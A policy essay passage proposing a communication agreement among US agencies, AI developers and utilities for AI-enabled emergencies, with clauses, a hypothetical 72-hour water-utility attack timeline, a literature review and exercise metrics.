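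Former employees are even harder to restrain. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing staff with the loss of shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then released them from those terms. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI threatened humanity. Someone who leaves a developer during an incident may know which safeguards failed and have no reason to wait for the evening statement.

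### Who would remain outside

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numerical values needed to run it, could sign an agreement like any other developer, but the anonymous volunteers who modify such models would not. The company would have little to contribute after an attack because it has no logs from downloaded copies, though it could still confirm which version had certain abilities or explain how users commonly remove the model's safeguards.

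Foreign companies can also sign, but an American court would find it hard to enforce the agreement against a developer whose staff and money are in China. Aviation partly solves this problem for foreign manufacturers through an annex to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The country where an aircraft was made can appoint a representative to the investigation, who brings advisers from the manufacturer. The representative and advisers do not have to sign the NTSB's party form, but its limits on releasing information still apply to them. AI has no such treaty. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could carry a request for a developer's records, but China would decide what to send.

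Security companies are a more immediate gap. CrowdStrike, Dragos and Gambit told the public about AI-enabled attacks before any developer or government had given a full account, and publicity helps such companies win customers. A centre could offer them early access to evidence and public credit for their findings in return for a day's notice before they publish. A company that had found the attack on its own would have little need for the evidence, and might value being first more than the centre's offer.

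## What would a workable agreement contain?

Security companies, foreign developers and former employees can speak publicly regardless of what others sign, so an agreement has to be useful without them. It could be a few pages that the FBI, CISA, HHS, state emergency offices and the frontier developers sign in advance. Victims can't sign in advance because nobody knows which organisations an attacker will choose, but they could join when an incident happens by accepting a one-page agreement to share draft statements, which would leave them free to speak to their customers.

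### What researchers have proposed

Most published plans for AI emergencies cover who should act but hardly mention who should speak. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer the most systematic method. They ask which government capabilities would help in many different crises, rather than trying to predict the most likely one. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to keep the scenarios distinct. Raters then judge whether each scenario calls for a given capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

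In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that all but one would need preparation before a crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule for setting priorities, and the paper concludes that "Coordination is the first thing to fix". But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios. Coordination seems to help in almost all cases but is rarely decisive. The researchers treat these rankings as tentative, which is appropriate given how few ratings there were and that their own team made them all. Their main advice, to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, requires so few resources that weak evidence is enough to justify it.

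*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a law requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer and the agency would each name contacts, and staff would answer an emergency line day and night. In Ortega's example, a developer learns that someone has used its model to target electricity workers with fake emails, and phones the agency six hours later. The agency then warns the grid's operators.

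Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Europe report. They advise developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined the UK's readiness for AI security incidents in a September 2025 report on emergency powers and incident reporting. Whittaker summarises that report in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers want NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead on AI risks across the federal government and companies to join regular tabletop exercises.

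Chatham House (2026), a London institute, advises governments to prepare ways of explaining an AI crisis that avoid panic and misattribution. Ortega and the Mengesha team don't discuss public messages, and the main recommendations of the Somani and Egan teams don't mention them. The best evidence on such messages comes from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026). In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

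A proposal for the first 72 hours, posted online in 2026 to invite criticism, has the most complete timetable. The developer preserves its logs before anyone interprets them, an independent evaluator checks the developer's account during the first day, officials decide on the second day what to do, and public communication comes on the third. This schedule suits the proposal's own example, a dangerous result that a laboratory notices before anyone outside does, but it would be far too slow for a town with no safe water.

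Nearly all these researchers recommend settling roles before a crisis, and several warn against leaving a government dependent on the developer's own account. None of them provides a text that rival companies could sign. The clauses below are one attempt at such a text.

### Who opens the centre, and who leads

CISA, the FBI, HHS and the emergency office of any affected state should each be able to open the centre. A developer should be able to request this and get an answer within an hour, but should not be able to open it alone, because a company expecting bad news could use the centre's procedures to delay the news.

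In the European exercises, officials without agreed triggers spent their time debating what they were facing. Nobody knows the number of deaths or the costs in the first hour, so a threshold based on them could not be applied in time, though it would be easy to defend afterwards. The agreement could use two thresholds. A standby call would follow when people in two or more places must protect themselves and the cause may be shared. The centre would open when evidence also suggests that a developer's records could change what responders do.

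During standby, developers would pause routine log deletion for 72 hours. The drawback is that they would keep conversations users expected them to delete. A low threshold would also cause false alarms, which the yearly review should count because people will stop answering calls if there are too many.

The agency that deals with the harm should lead public communication, whatever the cause. CISA would lead in a cyberattack, and HHS, or the CDC if HHS has delegated the job in writing, would lead in an outbreak. If people in three towns fall ill and nobody knows whether the cause is a germ or a hacked chlorine pump, they need medical advice first, so HHS would lead. It would keep the lead for 72 hours even if investigators found a hacker on the first night, because a handover during an emergency can leave two agencies believing they are in charge. CAISI could advise whichever agency leads,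 and the White House's task force would send its statements through the lead agency.

The government may also have a conflict of interest. In the European exercises, the state had funded the troublesome model, and officials found that acting against its developer meant admitting their own failure. A lead agency that funds or buys from an implicated company should disclose this in the centre's first release.

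### Contacts and speaking remits

Each party should name one contact and two deputies who can confirm an agreed list of facts without calling head office. Suppose seven organisations must join the first call and any one person has a 70% chance of answering within 15 minutes. With a single contact each, the chance that all seven join in time is only about 8% (0.7⁷). Adding two deputies raises each organisation's chance of joining to about 97%, and the chance that all seven join to about 83%. This assumes people miss calls independently, which would be false if a company's phones were down, so one deputy should use a different network.

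The agreement can have each party speak about what it can vouch for. Utilities would speak about their water, the FBI about the attackers, and each developer about its own model. Officials and companies will argue most over claims about a competitor's model. The agreement should leave those claims to the centre for a limited time.

The developers also run the chatbots that residents will ask about their water. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports a warning from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute that people use AI tools to spread disinformation after terror attacks and similar crises. The remit clause could ask developers to have their chatbots link to the official page and show when it last changed. It should ask for nothing more, because a government that dictated a chatbot's answers would have far more control over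 speech than a press centre needs.

### The clearance clock and the right to disagree

A party should be able to speak alone once the others have had a fair chance to comment. How long they need depends on what the party wants to publish.

| What the statement contains | Notice to the other parties | When the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that protects people, including "switch off our product" | None, only a copy | – |
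| A party's own service, mistakes or customers | 30 minutes | The party publishes |
| A finding about the AI's role | Two hours | The lead agency publishes, with any objection |
| A claim about another company's model | Until the centre publishes its finding, and at most 72 hours after it opens | The party may speak and must state its evidence |

The review period should start when a party sends the draft, because otherwise a reviewer could delay its start by not opening the message. The FBI may need more time before an arrest, so the agreement could allow one written extension of up to 12 hours, with a reason, but never for safety advice.

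A party that loses an argument over wording could add up to 50 words to the release under its own name. Recording dissent privately would keep the public message simpler, but it would let officials hide an objection that later proves right. Public notes may reduce trust somewhat, as the research on expert disagreement found, so the lead agency should settle small disagreements over wording by phone.

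### Secrets, sanctions and publication

The agreement needs a default for when a reviewer misses the date for reviewing a restricted detail. A software flaw would be published, while a method of growing a pathogen would stay secret and go to a second reviewer. Competing developers shouldn't read one another's logs, so each would give its records to the FBI or an independent evaluator, which would compare them.

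American law lets communications providers give customers' messages to the government without a warrant in an emergency that endangers life. The developers' lawyers should settle before an incident whether this covers conversations with chatbots.

A company that breaks the rules would lose access to the evidence but stay bound by the limits on speaking, as happened with Boeing. Officials can break the rules too, so if a governor or a White House aide names a company before the centre does, that company should be free to reply at once. Any party could leave with 90 days' notice, but not while the centre is open.

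The signatories should publish the whole text except the phone numbers, along with a list of developers that declined to sign. An attacker could study the timetable but would gain little from knowing that a statement is due within two hours. If the government and rival companies kept their agreement about what to tell the public secret, reporters could not hold anyone to it, and it would look like censorship if it leaked.

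### Seventy-two hours with the agreement

Suppose water pressure drops at four utilities in two states at 06:00 on a Tuesday. Alpha and Beta are rival developers that have signed the agreement. Gamma is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

| Hour | Who knows what | Clause that applies | What the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each utility sees only its own pressure fall | Safety advice needs no clearance | Each utility tells customers to boil water |
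| 1 | A state emergency office has heard from two utilities, and CISA from the other two | Standby; developers stop deleting logs | CISA: four utilities affected, cause unknown, next update at hour 3 |
| 5 | A security firm finds apparently AI-written code and an access key for Alpha's service on a pump controller | The centre opens and CISA leads | A holding statement that names no company |
| 9 | Alpha's logs show that the attacker asked about 11 utilities, including seven he has not touched | Contacts supply agreed facts | Nothing yet; the FBI and CISA phone the seven |
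| 11 | The seven have cut remote access to their pumps | Review of restricted detail | CISA: the attacker looked at 11 utilities, and we have reached them all |
| 20 | Beta finds an account that the attacker used to study network diagrams | Speaking remits | Alpha and Beta each confirm that they have closed an account |
| 26 | The FBI finds Gamma on a server the attacker rented | Remits, while CISA drafts a finding | The next update stays at hour 30 |
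| 30 | Beta disputes one word of the draft | Clearance clock; right to disagree | A joint account of the three models, with Beta's note |
| 48 | Tests show clean water in three towns; evaluators are reading the logs | Each utility speaks about its water | Three utilities lift their advice |
| 72 | Nobody knows who the attacker is or whether AI made a difference | The limit on claims about rivals has five hours left | A summary, a date for the evaluators' report and a lasting contact |

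At hour 5 the centre doesn't name Alpha, because a thief could have stolen the key from one of its customers. At hour 9 Alpha's contact can pass on the list of targets without asking her lawyers, since "other targets" is one of the agreed facts. The public gets that news two hours later, so that the seven utilities can act before the attacker learns of it.

Reporters learn about Alpha and Beta at hour 20 and spend the next morning asking which company's model attacked the water. CISA sends round its draft at hour 28 and publishes this at hour 30:

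> The attacker used at least three AI models. Alpha's model wrote code that searched for pump controllers. Beta's model summarised stolen network diagrams. The attacker also ran Gamma, which anyone can download, on a rented server. We do not know which of them, if any, wrote the commands that changed the pumps. Note from Beta: we believe the diagrams were public documents, not stolen ones.

The statement doesn't claim that the attacker has lost access to AI. A company that hosts its own model can block users or shut the model down, but hardly any of these measures work on a model whose weights are public, as Neilon (2024) explains in *From Crisis to Control*.

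The statement doesn't name a culprit either. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting by itself. It is hard to fight China while asking for its help, so a careless sentence about a rented server in Asia could do more damage than any error about Alpha or Beta.

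### The same attack without it

The decisive step is at hour 9, when Alpha finds the other seven targets in its records. Without an agreement, the FBI sends the access key to Alpha through the company's general form for police requests. The night-shift employee cannot tell whether the request is genuine and passes it to a lawyer, who reads it at hour 15. Alpha's search takes the same four hours as before. The FBI gets the list at hour 19, five hours after the attacker hits three of the seven.

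At hour 26 a reporter phones both companies. Alpha replies, accurately, that its model refused to write commands for the pumps and that the attacker "turned to other models". Beta takes this as an accusation and replies, also accurately, that Alpha's model had found the pumps. Neither company knows about Gamma. The FBI does, but nobody has the job of telling the public. By evening the governor has blamed Beta for an attack that Gamma may have carried out.

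The times are invented, so they cannot prove that an agreement would save ten hours, but they do show where it would matter most. The early warning to the seven utilities depends on the contacts and the agreed facts, which a one-page reporting rule like Ortega's could also provide. The clearance clock and the right to disagree would make it harder for two accurate statements to mislead people, though they would not protect anyone's water.

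### How exercises can test it

The actual contacts should get unannounced test calls at night, and press officers and company lawyers should rehearse the whole timetable at least once a year.

| Measure | How to count it | How a team could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to first statement | From the standby call to the first release that tells people what to do | Publish something vague, so vague releases don't count |
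| Contradictions | Pairs of statements by the parties that cannot both be true | Say nothing |
| Corrections | Published errors, and the minutes from discovering each one to correcting it | Never admit an error |
| Facts held too long | Safety facts that someone in the centre knew for 30 minutes without passing them on | Avoid asking for facts |

These measures have to be used together, because a team that stayed silent for three days would have no contradictions or corrections but would fail badly on the other two.

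Smith and colleagues describe four RAND exercises that recorded the issues participants raised and the capabilities and plans they wanted. Participants chose to discuss the public's reaction in only two of them. A test of this agreement would need people playing reporters and residents, so that participants had to address the public's reaction.

Planners could also compare teams that have the agreement with teams that don't. Suppose teams without it take an average of 90 minutes to publish a useful statement and teams with it take 60, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes in each group. About 17 teams on each side would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND's sessions last two hours and need at least ten people, so the comparison would take 34 sessions and at least 340 people. That is too many cabinet officials to recruit, but state and county press officers could take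 part over a year.

The choice of scenarios matters as much as the number of sessions. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 scenarios that once guided American emergency planning involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities also leaned toward terrorism. An agreement on public statements could borrow their method by combining the answers to three questions: whether a person directed the AI, whether more than one developer is involved, and whether any company holds logs. That gives eight scenarios, only one of which is the water attack above.

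Exercises should also include surprises, such as an unreachable lead agency or a developer that wrongly reports it has closed every account. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, urges NATO to rehearse attacks that disrupt infrastructure while AI-enabled attacks compromise public communications. A joint exercise could include a forged release in the centre's name telling people the water is safe.

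After each exercise or real emergency, someone from outside the centre should publish a review within 60 days. Egan and colleagues also recommend a standing mechanism for such reviews. The agreement should expire after two years unless the parties renew it, because old plans tend to stay in use by default. The American scenarios date from the mid-2000s and, according to the Mengesha team, kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

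### Will any plan fit the real event?

An agreement written around a single scenario, such as one criminal using one model to attack one water utility, could fail in a different kind of incident. Britain prepared for an influenza pandemic, which headed its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and its plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

The agreement can leave out most of the details that are hardest to predict. A phone list is useful whoever the attacker is, and so is a rule that safety advice needs no clearance. In Smith's exercises, participants who did not know whom to blame looked for steps that would make sense in any case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Planners for terrorism and pandemics also have to prepare without knowing what will happen or when, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper by Wasil and colleagues,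 draws on their methods for that reason. Chatham House favours "off-the-shelf" arrangements, which officials negotiate in calm times so that decision-makers do not have to start from nothing in a crisis, when they have little time.

The objection still applies to the time limits. An outbreak may unfold over months, and a 72-hour ban on claims about rivals could expire before anyone had identified the pathogen. A cyberattack could also disable the lead agency. The lead agency, or a named substitute, should therefore be able to suspend or extend any clause in writing, provided it publishes the reason the same day. This power should not apply to the clauses protecting the freedom to issue a safety warning at once and each party's freedom to admit its own failures.
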